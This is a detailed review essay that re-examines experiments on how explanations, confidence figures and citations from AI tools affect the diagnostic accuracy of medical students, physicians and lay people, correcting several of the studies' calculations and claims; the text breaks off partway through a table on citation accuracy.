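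### The percentages may have contained no warning

Percentages can warn students only if they tend to be lower when the advice is wrong, but Khanna and colleagues do not report the percentages that students saw on the 15 questions. Their worked example is a 70/30 split between atorvastatin and fenofibrate. In their mathematical model, they assume that the recommended drug gets the same percentage in every case, and they write that the two formats "convey identical information". If the real advice also gave the same percentage every time, there was little reason to expect percentages to help students spot errors.

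The paper's policy analysis provides indirect evidence. When GPT-4o's confidence was above a cut-off, its answers were right 74.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for all answers. Answers above the cut-off made up 52% of cases, so the rest must have been right about 72% of the time. Knowing which side of the cut-off an answer fell on would therefore barely have helped a student judge whether it was right.

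In the working draft, Khanna and colleagues report very different numbers. GPT-4o's confidence exceeded 85% in 45% of cases, and those answers were right 91% of the time. The other answers would then have been right only about 59% of the time, so a percentage that separated the two groups would have usefully warned students about the less reliable answers. Khanna and colleagues don't explain in either version how they measured confidence or whether it was the percentage that students saw.

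The experiment therefore shows only that its percentages did not stop explanations from doing harm, not whether informative percentages protect people from wrong advice. Publishing the 15 pairs of percentages would help settle whether they could have prevented that harm.

### How an explanation could add weight to a recommendation

Khanna and colleagues describe persuasion with a modified version of Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence. Suppose that a model chooses among *n* options and is right with probability μ. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the other options. If a student first gives option *k* a probability of *p*, and the model then recommends *k*, her new probability should be:

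P(k) = pμ ÷ [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/(n − 1)]

An explanation multiplies the weight of the recommended option by exp(λq):

P(k) = pμ·exp(λq) ÷ [pμ·exp(λq) + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/(n − 1)]

Here *q* is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the student. If λ is zero, the explanation has no effect and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.73 and a question has five options. Each wrong option has a (1 − 0.73)/4 = 0.0675 chance of being the model's recommendation. A student assigns a probability of 0.50 to the correct option and 0.20 to a wrong option, which the model then recommends. She multiplies each of her initial probabilities by the chance that the model would make this recommendation if that option were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The last column shows the result if an explanation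 doubles the weight of the recommended option.

| Option | First probability | Weight after the advice | Bayes' rule | With an explanation factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True option | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.0675 = 0.034 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Wrong option that the model recommends | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.73 = 0.146 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Other three options together | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.0675 = 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

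The student would abandon her correct answer by applying Bayes' rule alone. She can't know that this recommendation is one of the model's mistakes, and giving it the weight justified by the model's record lowers her probability for the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.17. So some of the switching that experiments count as overreliance is a reasonable response to advice that is usually right. In this example, the explanation accounts only for the further fall to 0.10. If the model had recommended the correct answer, Bayes' rule would have raised her probability for it to 0.92, and the explanation would have raised it to 0.96. The same explanation factor therefore lowers her probability for the correct answer more when the model is wrong (about seven percentage points) than it raises it when the model is right (about four).

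Khanna and colleagues also ran the calculation backwards. From each change of mind, they worked out how accurate the student must have thought the model was if she was following Bayes' rule. The formula for this implied accuracy, where π is her final probability for the recommended option, is:

Implied accuracy = π(1 − p)/(n − 1) ÷ [p(1 − π) + π(1 − p)/(n − 1)]

The paper's illustration of this formula is wrong. A student moves from 0.30 to 0.85 after a recommendation, which Khanna and colleagues say implies an accuracy of about 0.85, 12 points above the true figure of 0.73. But the formula gives 0.149 ÷ (0.045 + 0.149), or about 0.77. A student who applied Bayes' rule correctly using the true accuracy would have moved to 0.82, so this student overshot only slightly.

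When the model was right, students' average implied accuracy was 83.9% without explanations and 88.2% with them. When it was wrong, the figures were 75.8% and 79.2%. These averages correspond to an explanation factor of roughly 1.4 for right advice and 1.2 for wrong advice, well below the 2 in the example. Students overestimated the advice's accuracy by 10.9 points without an explanation and by 15.2 points with one, so the explanation added only 4.3 points to the overestimate. The paper's abstract highlights the 15.2-point figure.

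The instructions also gave the model's accuracy only as above 70%. A student who guessed 80% was mistaken, but her guess was consistent with what she knew.

The model of persuasion also assumes that explanations are equally convincing on average when the advice is right and when it is wrong. The paper argues that this must be so because a language model writes its explanation without access to the true answer. This does not follow, because the language model writes from a description of the patient that contains clues to the right answer. An argument for the wrong drug may have to ignore a test result or misstate a guideline, and an expert might notice. Khanna and colleagues did not report ratings of the explanations' quality, so they did not test the assumption directly. The students mostly failed to resist the wrong explanations, but experienced physicians might have done better.

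### Confidence and competence

Khanna and colleagues measured confidence by squaring the five probabilities and adding the results. The score is 1 for complete certainty and 0.2 for an even split. Explanations raised the average from 0.890 to 0.922 when the model was right, and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. For a student choosing between only two drugs, the increase with wrong advice is equivalent to going from 91% to 94% sure of the preferred one. Students who received wrong advice were therefore nearly certain even without an explanation, and a doctor that certain has little reason to look the drug up or ask a colleague.

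Explanations also made students change their probabilities more, especially after wrong advice. The paper treats this as a loss of discernment, but the same pattern would be expected if explanations made all advice somewhat more persuasive. Wrong advice probably contradicted students' first answers more often than right advice did, which gave them more room to change.

Khanna and colleagues then divided students at the median by the accuracy of their first answers, which they call competence, and by their initial confidence. Confident students with low competence benefited most from explanations, gaining 14.9 points when the model was right and losing 3.7 when it was wrong. Competent students with low confidence gained 3.6 points when the model was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. After weighting for how often the model was right, the first group gained 9.9 points and the second lost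 0.7. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations help students whose confidence is unjustified and harm those who are sensibly unsure.

The analysis was exploratory, and the evidence for that conclusion is weak. In the regression for wrong advice, explanations lowered competent students' accuracy by an estimated 9.3 points more than less competent students', but the standard error was 6.3, so the difference was not statistically significant. Competent students were also more accurate without explanations, so their accuracy had further to fall. After wrong advice, explanations lowered the accuracy of the most competent quarter from 25.5% to 15.5% and that of the least competent quarter from 9.2% to 6.6%. The top three quarters each lost about 40% of the probability that they would otherwise have put on the right drug, and the bottom quarter lost 28%. So competence did not detectably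 protect students against a wrong explanation, nor did it make them unusually gullible.

The paper also reports that explanations lowered the overall accuracy of the most competent quarter by 2.0 points, but its own method gives a gain of 0.4 points. This quarter gained 4.2 points when the model was right and lost 10.0 when it was wrong, and the method weights those changes by 73% and 27%.

### Showing explanations only when the model is confident

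If explanations help when a model is right and do harm when it is wrong, one remedy is to show them only when the model is probably right. Khanna and colleagues propose that regulators allow this, and criticise the European Union's AI Act for what they describe as a requirement to explain every recommendation. They estimate that showing explanations only when the model's confidence is high would raise accuracy by 4.4 points, while always showing them would raise it by 3.3.

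The comparison is faulty because the 4.4-point gain applies only to the 52% of cases in which students would see an explanation. They would gain nothing in the other 48%, so the average gain over all cases is about 2.3 points. A second proposal, to show explanations only to less competent users, has the same problem. Its 4.7-point gain applies to half the students, so the average gain over all students is about 2.4 points. By the paper's figures, both rules would lower average accuracy compared with always showing explanations.

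Withholding explanations improves average accuracy only where they do more harm than good. Answers below the confidence cut-off were still right about 72% of the time, so explanations would probably have helped on average there too. For a confidence rule to improve accuracy, the model's confidence must separate its right answers from its wrong ones much better than GPT-4o's apparently did here.

Even then, the rule would remove only the explanation. The wrong recommendation, which caused most of the harm in this experiment, would stay on the screen. Withholding the recommendation as well might protect people more, but they would also lose the model's right answers in those cases. Khanna and colleagues tested neither policy. Students in each group saw the same format throughout, so nobody had to interpret a missing explanation. Clinicians who used such a system might learn that a missing explanation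 means low confidence and treat it as a warning.

The paper's estimates that these policies would be worth billions of dollars a year are extrapolated from students' drug choices to an assumed 500 million diagnoses. The stated value for universal explanations is $1.82 billion, but the multiplication described in the paper gives $181.5 billion.

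## Primary care physicians shown explanations of skin diagnoses

Practising physicians may be better than students at noticing what is wrong with an explanation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 153 primary care physicians, 320 medical students and 623 lay people an AI's diagnoses of skin conditions, with several kinds of explanation. Text from a language model made lay people more likely to follow the AI, including when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, but they got only 11.5% of cases right without help, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. The researchers' conclusion that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors is therefore doubtful.

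*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The figures below come from the December 2025 preprint. Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, described the journal version in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026). The two main results it gives for lay people, about 13% and 21%, match the preprint.

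### The experiment

An image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into a fixed set of diseases, made every diagnosis. Xu and colleagues then gave the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, and asked it to list the visible features that supported the diagnosis. GPT-4V therefore also produced supporting explanations for the wrong diagnoses. Unlike in the radiologist experiment, changing the format did not change the diagnosis. The design is less like using a chatbot, which usually produces both the diagnosis and the reasons for it.

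Each participant saw one of four displays:

- the diagnosis alone, with the classifier's confidence in it
- a heat map of the parts of the photograph that contributed most to the diagnosis
- three similar photographs of patients with the suggested disease
- GPT-4V's text explanation

The preprint does not make clear whether the last three displays also included the classifier's confidence.

The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Some diagnosed each photograph, then saw the output and answered again. The others saw the output from the start and answered again after it disappeared. The four displays and two orders made eight groups, with about 19 physicians in each if the groups were equal.

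Physicians looked at 12 photographs without any patient history and typed the three diagnoses they thought most likely, in order. Ten of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that appears in the skin. The AI diagnosed eight of these correctly. The other two photographs showed other common conditions, and the AI was right three quarters of the time on those. Each physician therefore saw two or three wrong diagnoses from the AI.

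The classifier's average accuracy across the four main diseases was 47.8% in testing, but Xu and colleagues picked photographs that would make it right about 79% of the time. Physicians using its ordinary output would see many more errors and would probably benefit less.

Lay people had an easier task. They decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, after a short tutorial on telling them apart. The AI was wrong about two of the photographs.

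### Lay people followed the AI most when it came with text

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
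| Text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who gave a wrong answer when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. The losses in the table therefore directly measure how many more people gave the AI's wrong answer after seeing it.

Compared with showing the diagnosis alone, adding text raised lay people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, adding text would improve their average accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The AI was right 83% of the time in this experiment, so the text appeared to help overall.

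Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.183 and p = 0.108). But the gap between people's results with right and wrong advice was significantly wider with text than with the diagnosis alone (p = 0.032). This is fairly good evidence that text made lay people follow the AI more, and weaker evidence about how much harm it did.

The explanations rarely mentioned features that were not there. More often, they overstated how well real but ambiguous features fit the diagnosis. In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's reasons included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person can see in the photograph that the mole is uneven, but it takes training to know that some harmless moles are uneven too.

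Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was wrong, well-rated text lowered lay people's performance by 12.0 points more than well-rated heat maps did. For poorly rated explanations, the difference was 4.6 points and not significant. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT's news office, Zewe (2026) reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. That fits the results when the AI was right, where text outperformed heat maps only among poorly rated explanations, but not the results when it was wrong.

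### No clear difference between displays for physicians

Without the AI, physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. Both figures were much higher with the AI, and the table shows the gains in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Display | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) | +45.0 (35.2 to 54.8) |
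| Heat map | +21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) | +48.8 (39.2 to 58.4) |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) | +43.8 (33.3 to 54.3) |
| Text explanation | +17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) | +36.9 (27.5 to 46.3) |

Text explanations produced the smallest gain on both measures. On the first diagnosis, the gain was 8.1 points smaller than with the diagnosis alone, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger. The difference was not close to significant under either reported p-value, 0.268 in the main text or 0.205 in a supplementary table. The second fits the interval better.

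Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the displays did not differ significantly in final accuracy. In the press coverage, Zewe omits this and reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". Readers could take that as a reason to remove explanations from clinical tools. The ranking of the displays also depends on the measure, since physicians with heat maps gained most when the researchers counted all three diagnoses.

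Dermatologists may benefit more from explanations than primary care physicians do. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy when shown only an AI's predictions and 82.7% when also shown explanations. The gain was significant, but 20 did worse with explanations, and the averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

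Text explanations also made the primary care physicians slightly more confident, by 3.5 points. With text, the more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI). Xu and colleagues describe this as better calibration, but the correlation does not show that any physician's confidence matched their accuracy. Judging by its p-value, it also comes from only about 26 physicians.

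### Did physicians reject the wrong diagnoses?

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by between 0 and 2.1 points depending on the display, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues infer that physicians relied on their own training instead of the AI's mistaken advice. In their abstract, they describe physicians as benefiting whether or not the AI was right, although they found no significant benefit when it was wrong. In the press article, Zewe reports that clinicians "caught AI errors".

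Accuracy is a poor measure of whether physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses, because their first answers were usually wrong too. For example, a physician might diagnose a Lyme disease rash as psoriasis, then switch to pityriasis rosea because the AI suggested it. She has adopted the AI's error, but her accuracy hasn't changed because both answers are wrong. If physicians were as inaccurate on the photographs the AI misdiagnosed as on the rest, nearly nine in ten of their first answers were wrong.

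Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers only cases where the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. About half the physicians answered before seeing the AI's output, and each saw two or three wrong AI diagnoses. If they started with the right answer 11.5% of the time, the experiment had only about 20 such cases, or about five for each display.

A rough calculation shows how much overreliance could go undetected in these results. On the four main diseases, the AI was right eight times out of ten, and physicians' accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points on average. If the whole gain came from cases where the AI was right, accuracy in those cases would have risen by about 27 points, to roughly 38%. Physicians would then have switched to the AI's correct answer in about 30% of those cases that they had first got wrong.

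If the primary care physicians could not tell the AI's right diagnoses from its wrong ones and put its diagnosis first 30% of the time, they would adopt its errors about as often as the radiologists who read step-by-step explanations. But their accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong would fall only from 11.5% to about 8%. In a group of 19 physicians, that is one or two fewer correct answers, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

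The three-diagnosis format could conceal even more adoption of wrong diagnoses. By the same reasoning, physicians included the AI's diagnosis among their three in about 70% of the cases where it was right. If they included its wrong diagnoses as often, their scores would barely have changed, because adding a wrong diagnosis lowers a score only if it pushes out the right one.

The preprint's results section does not report how often physicians typed the AI's wrong diagnosis before and after seeing its output, which would directly measure whether they adopted its errors. It does include examples of physicians following the AI to a wrong answer. The researchers recorded every diagnosis the physicians typed, so they could still count how often this happened.

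The physicians may have been cautious. They seldom put the AI's diagnosis first even when it was right, so they may also have rejected many of its wrong ones. That would reflect a general reluctance to follow the AI, which also led them to miss many correct diagnoses. The experiment provides little evidence that they could tell good advice from bad.

Other research gives some reason to doubt that they did. In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment, physicians with less training in reading images were more likely to give wrong diagnoses after wrong advice, and primary care physicians are in a similar position with rare skin diseases. In an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, an AI that was right 47% of the time widened the gap between physicians' accuracy on light and dark skin. Discussing that experiment, Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians may adopt more wrong predictions as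 an AI becomes less accurate, especially in harder cases.

### Experience and the "deferential" label

Xu and colleagues also sorted participants by how they responded to the AI's errors. They called participants deferential if their final answers were correct only when the AI was right, and non-deferential if they got at least one case right when the AI was wrong.

A person can meet this definition without paying any attention to the AI. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting two particular cases wrong and a 69% chance of getting three wrong, so most such physicians would count as deferential. A lay person who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would have only a 9% chance of getting both cases wrong, so the label is stronger evidence of deference in the lay experiment.

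This affects two of the study's conclusions, the first being that deferential people are less skilled. Before seeing the AI's output, deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time and non-deferential ones 72.5%. Among physicians, the gap was about 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. They may be right, but some gap would appear even if nobody followed the AI, because people avoid the "deferential" label only by getting a case right when the AI is wrong.

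The other conclusion, that experience protects people, is hard to separate from differences in how accurate people are without an AI. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among medical students than among physicians doing the same task (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0), and it was also higher among people who knew less about skin disease. But students who know less dermatology will miss more of these cases with or without an AI. Xu and colleagues also report that students relied on the AI more than physicians did whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence, though it has the same weakness if the two groups started from different levels of accuracy. Greater skill can even increase the measured harm, as it seemed to among the more competent students in Wuhan, because people who start with more correct answers have more that can be changed to wrong ones.

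A difference between students and physicians does not establish Columbia DBMI's claim that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The physicians were not especially experienced, averaging six years in practice, and the researchers recruited them partly through online platforms. One regression table includes an estimate for physicians under 18, so at least one participant's recorded age or profession must be wrong.

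### Seeing the AI's answer first

Among physicians shown text explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19.0 percentage points higher when the AI's output came first, the largest increase for any display. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to physicians anchoring on the AI's answer. They call their results clear evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

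The 19-point difference is weaker evidence than it seems. With about 19 physicians in each group, it amounts to about four people and has a standard error of around 15 points. The results section gives no p-value beside it. It is also the largest of four differences, and the largest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate. Among lay people, seeing the AI first raised the deferential share by 8.4 points on average, but the increase was not significant for any display. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either physicians or lay people.

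A trial with a language model that made its own diagnoses found a small difference in the opposite direction. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six vignettes and a customised GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered with ordinary resources such as internet search, pasted their answers into the chat and then revised them. Both groups could also get a table that compared their diagnoses with the model's and criticised each one.

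Graders scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who saw the model's answer before giving their own averaged 85%, and those who answered first and then saw the model's averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). The 75% average for ordinary resources comes from the second group's answers before they saw the model's. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

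This result is consistent with the idea that seeing an AI's answer first makes people defer to it. The model alone averaged 87%, well above physicians with ordinary resources, so deferring to it would raise the average score. Deferring could still do harm when the model was wrong, but Everett and colleagues do not report those cases separately. The closest evidence they give is from the group that answered before consulting the model. After consulting it, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12 (8%). All but one of the falls were by a single point out of four. In some of those 12 cases, physicians presumably gave up a right answer for a wrong one, though they could also lose a point by dropping a useful test.

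The trial also showed that asking the physician to answer first can influence the model's analysis. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. They checked 58 cases from two of the vignettes. The list that the model was meant to produce independently included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% of the time for a matched physician's diagnoses that it had not seen.

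A physician who tells the model a wrong first diagnosis may find it repeated on the model's list and take this as confirmation. The classifier in the skin experiment could not copy the physicians' diagnoses, because it never received them. Committing to a diagnosis first may still protect physicians from anchoring on a chatbot's answer, but they should not enter their diagnosis in the chat until the model has given its own.

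## Physicians shown answers with citations

In an August 2026 preprint, Chanda and colleagues tested how physicians use citations, which give them something to check besides the model's own argument and so should make wrong answers easier to catch. When the model was wrong, physicians who had the right answer nearly always kept it if they thought none of the cited passages supported the model. If they thought at least one did, they gave up their right answer about two-thirds of the time. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, but it doesn't establish that citations cause physicians to accept errors, because the physicians judged the support themselves after seeing the model's answer, and every answer they saw had citations.

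### The experiment

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question. A language model then receives the question and those passages and gives an answer that cites them. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a cited passage may not have influenced the answer.

CORA searched 72 European guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook. One model checked whether the passages were sufficient and, if not, reworded the search up to twice. The ten best passages then went to Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers. Chanda and colleagues drew questions only from the 45% for which CORA had rated its evidence sufficient, so the physicians saw the system under favourable conditions.

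The participants were 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions taken mostly from medical exams. For each question, the physician:

1. chose an answer without help
2. saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, and rated each passage as "Supports" or "Does not support"
3. kept or changed the first answer.

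CORA chose an option without writing an argument for it, so the experiment separates the effect of citations from that of explanations better than an experiment with most chatbots would. The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources so that physicians would judge the text rather than the textbook's reputation. They did not tell physicians beforehand that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

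Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy improved for 37 physicians and fell for one. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions (calculated from the paper's counts), so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the citations. Some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second look, or after reading the same textbook pages without CORA's answer. But the passages seem to have helped little when CORA's answer was wrong. All 110 corrections came when CORA was right, and none came in the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong, even though the physicians had read the passages. Some of these physicians had presumably chosen the same wrong option as CORA and saw no reason to reconsider.

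### Switching with and without perceived support

The table splits cases by whether the physician judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer. The first row gives relative AI reliance (RAIR) and the second relative self-reliance (RSR).

| Cases | No supporting passage | At least one supporting passage | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
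| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When physicians believed that a passage supported CORA, they switched to right advice 77% of the time and gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%). The gap between these rates could easily be due to chance, so there was little sign that they could tell CORA's right answers from its wrong ones. They were better at this when they saw no support, switching to right advice 34% of the time and giving up a right answer 8% of the time.

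Perceived support was still a useful guide on average. Physicians found a supporting passage for 81% of CORA's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones (calculated from the published percentages). Among the disagreements in the table, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where the physician saw support. Switching to CORA's answer in those cases is sensible, but a physician who does so will also accept most of the wrong answers that come with a convincing passage.

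Physicians also made errors by being too sceptical. CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where physicians saw no support, and they rejected its answer in 33 of those 50. Across the whole table, they rejected 61 right answers from CORA and abandoned 17 of their own. Chanda and colleagues regard abandoning a right answer as the more dangerous error, but physicians missed corrections more than three times as often.

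The table includes only 17 of the 23 overturned right answers, and Chanda and colleagues do not explain the other six. By subtraction, CORA was right in all six. In each, the physician had agreed with CORA on the right answer and then changed to a wrong one. In four, the physician had also rated a passage as supporting the right answer. These changes may have been slips, or something in a passage may have raised a doubt. Either way, the physician did not adopt an error from CORA, so counting all 23 as overreliance would overstate it by about a third.

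Physicians who had the right answer abandoned it in 6 of 473 cases (1.3%) when CORA agreed with them, which gives a rough baseline for how often reconsideration alone leads physicians to drop a correct answer. When CORA was wrong, they abandoned it in 17 of 48 cases (35%). The questions CORA got wrong were probably harder, so physicians may have been less sure of their answers to begin with. Even so, reconsideration alone seems unlikely to explain most of the 17 changes.

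### How a passage on the right disease can look like proof

Chanda and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from passages that are on the same subject as an answer but don't show that it is right. One of their questions involved two types of rosacea, a disease that reddens the face. An invented case with the same two diagnoses shows how the problem could arise.

A woman has flushing, lasting redness across her cheeks and small visible blood vessels, but no spots. She has erythematotelangiectatic rosacea, the type that consists of redness and visible vessels. The model chooses papulopustular rosacea and cites a textbook passage that describes it as lasting redness in the centre of the face, often with flushing, together with crops of bumps and spots.

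The physician compares the cited passage with the patient. The passage names the model's diagnosis and mentions redness and flushing, both of which she has. But redness and flushing occur in both types, so they don't help tell the two apart. Spots would distinguish them, and she has none. To notice this, the physician has to look for findings that the patient lacks and compare the passage with a description of the other type, which the model has not cited.

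Similarly, a passage about treatment may correctly show that doxycycline works for rosacea without showing that it is suitable for a pregnant patient.

The rating question may have encouraged physicians to match passages to answers in this way. They judged whether the text contained "enough information that supports the LLM's answer", and could reasonably say yes to a passage that merely fit the answer. Asking whether the text ruled out the other options would have been a harder test.

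Chanda and colleagues reason that no source could have supported a wrong answer, so physicians who saw support for one must have been mistaken. This inference is only as reliable as the exam answer keys. If a key was out of date, a physician who followed a current guideline would count as misled. Outdated keys are probably uncommon, but the main result is based on 23 cases with perceived support, so a few wrong keys among them would change it noticeably.

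### Whether the citations caused the switching

Physicians rated the support after seeing CORA's answer, so being persuaded could have led them to see support in the passages, rather than the support persuading them. A physician inclined to accept CORA's answer might read an ambiguous passage as supporting it. One who was certain the answer was wrong would keep her own and might also see no support for CORA's in the passages. The 92% resistance when physicians saw no support could then mostly reflect how much they knew. Chanda and colleagues told participants to judge support separately from whether the answer was right, and repeated this above every rating, but could not check whether participants did so.

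Their data would allow a better test. Three physicians rated the passages for 192 of the questions, so one could classify each physician's case by whether the other two thought the passages supported the answer. If physicians still gave up right answers more often when the other two had seen support, the reason could not be that physicians who were persuaded by an answer then rated its passages as supportive. Hard questions might still produce both convincing passages and unsure physicians, but that is a smaller problem.

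A more serious limitation is that no group saw answers without citations. Chanda and colleagues write that physicians treat the presence of citations as "a proxy for correctness". Their results do not support this, because physicians also saw passages in the cases where they resisted 92% of the time. How they read the passages made the difference. Without citations, physicians shown CORA's wrong answers might have kept more or fewer than 65% of their right answers. Citations may therefore have done harm overall, or they may have protected physicians by exposing the answers that had no support.

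The confidence intervals for the two resistance rates are wide but far apart, at 79% to 100% without perceived support and 17% to 53% with it. They account for differences between physicians but not between questions. The wrong answers came from at most 44 questions (again calculated from the paper's counts), so a few especially misleading ones could have strongly affected the rates. The questions covered treatment and other topics as well as diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues do not report RAIR and RSR for diagnosis alone, so the result for wrong diagnoses could be stronger or weaker than the table shows.

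### Experiments that added or removed sources

The best evidence on the effect of citations themselves comes from lay people, and it suggests the opposite. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 Americans answered obscure factual questions with help from a language model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it included three links to sources.

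| Answer shown | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, whereas explanations raised agreement with both. (Agreement with wrong answers was so high because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

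The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so anyone who read them closely could find information that contradicted a wrong answer. CORA's physicians, however, saw answers that the model had chosen from the same passages it cited, and a wrong answer produced that way is more likely to resemble its sources. The two experiments are therefore compatible, because sources help when they visibly conflict with a wrong answer but probably don't when they seem to support it.

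People also have to read the sources, and in the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source were right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open any. Participants chose whether to open sources, so the difference may partly reflect more careful people being more likely to open them.

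Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found even less checking in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants checked citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had them, even counting a mouse hover as a check. Citations raised trust even when they were random links from other participants' questions, though less than relevant links did. This comes closer to showing that the mere presence of citations matters, but Ding and colleagues measured stated trust, not whether people acted on the answers.

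The CORA experiment required physicians to rate every passage, so they could not skip any. In a clinic, many would probably not read the passages and might never discover that a wrong answer lacked support, so resistance to such answers would likely be lower than the 92% measured in the experiment.

Trials with other clinicians have mostly measured opinions. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl et al., 2026), 30 urologists used ten cancer cases to compare ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows previews of its source text. They trusted UroBot more and found its sources easier to verify. UroBot's recommendations were also right more often (73% compared with 50%), so the greater trust was at least partly deserved. But these opinions don't show whether UroBot's citations would make urologists more likely to accept its mistakes.

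Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate the accuracy of an answer from the quality of its citations. Physicians would see right and wrong answers, each paired with passages that truly support the answer, passages that only match its subject, passages that contradict it, or no passages at all. The most informative comparison would be between wrong answers with passages on the right subject and wrong answers with none. Any difference in how often physicians gave up right answers would be the effect of the citations. (True support for a wrong answer may be impossible to find, so researchers might have to use an outdated source or leave that combination out.)

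Such an experiment would need to be much larger than the CORA study, which had 92 decisions about wrong model answers in total. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in RSR from 65% to 50% due to citations, researchers would need about 170 decisions per group in which the physician was first right and the model was wrong. About half of the CORA study's decisions about wrong answers met that condition, so each group would need around 330 decisions about wrong answers.

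### How often medical citations support their claims

The danger that Chanda and colleagues describe is small if misleading citations are rare. The physicians in their study judged that 60.6% of CORA's individual passages supported its answers. Newer models can quote sources accurately, but the quotes often support only part of a claim.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions based on American guidelines for heart disease and diabetes. Each model received the relevant sections of the guidelines and had to back every claim with an exact quote. The researchers checked the quotes by computer, allowing for small differences in formatting, and used another language model to judge whether the quotes supported the claims. The table shows results for six of the models as shares of all the claims each model made.

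| Model | Had an accurate quote | Quote supported at least part of the claim | Quote supported the whole claim | Whole claim supported after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
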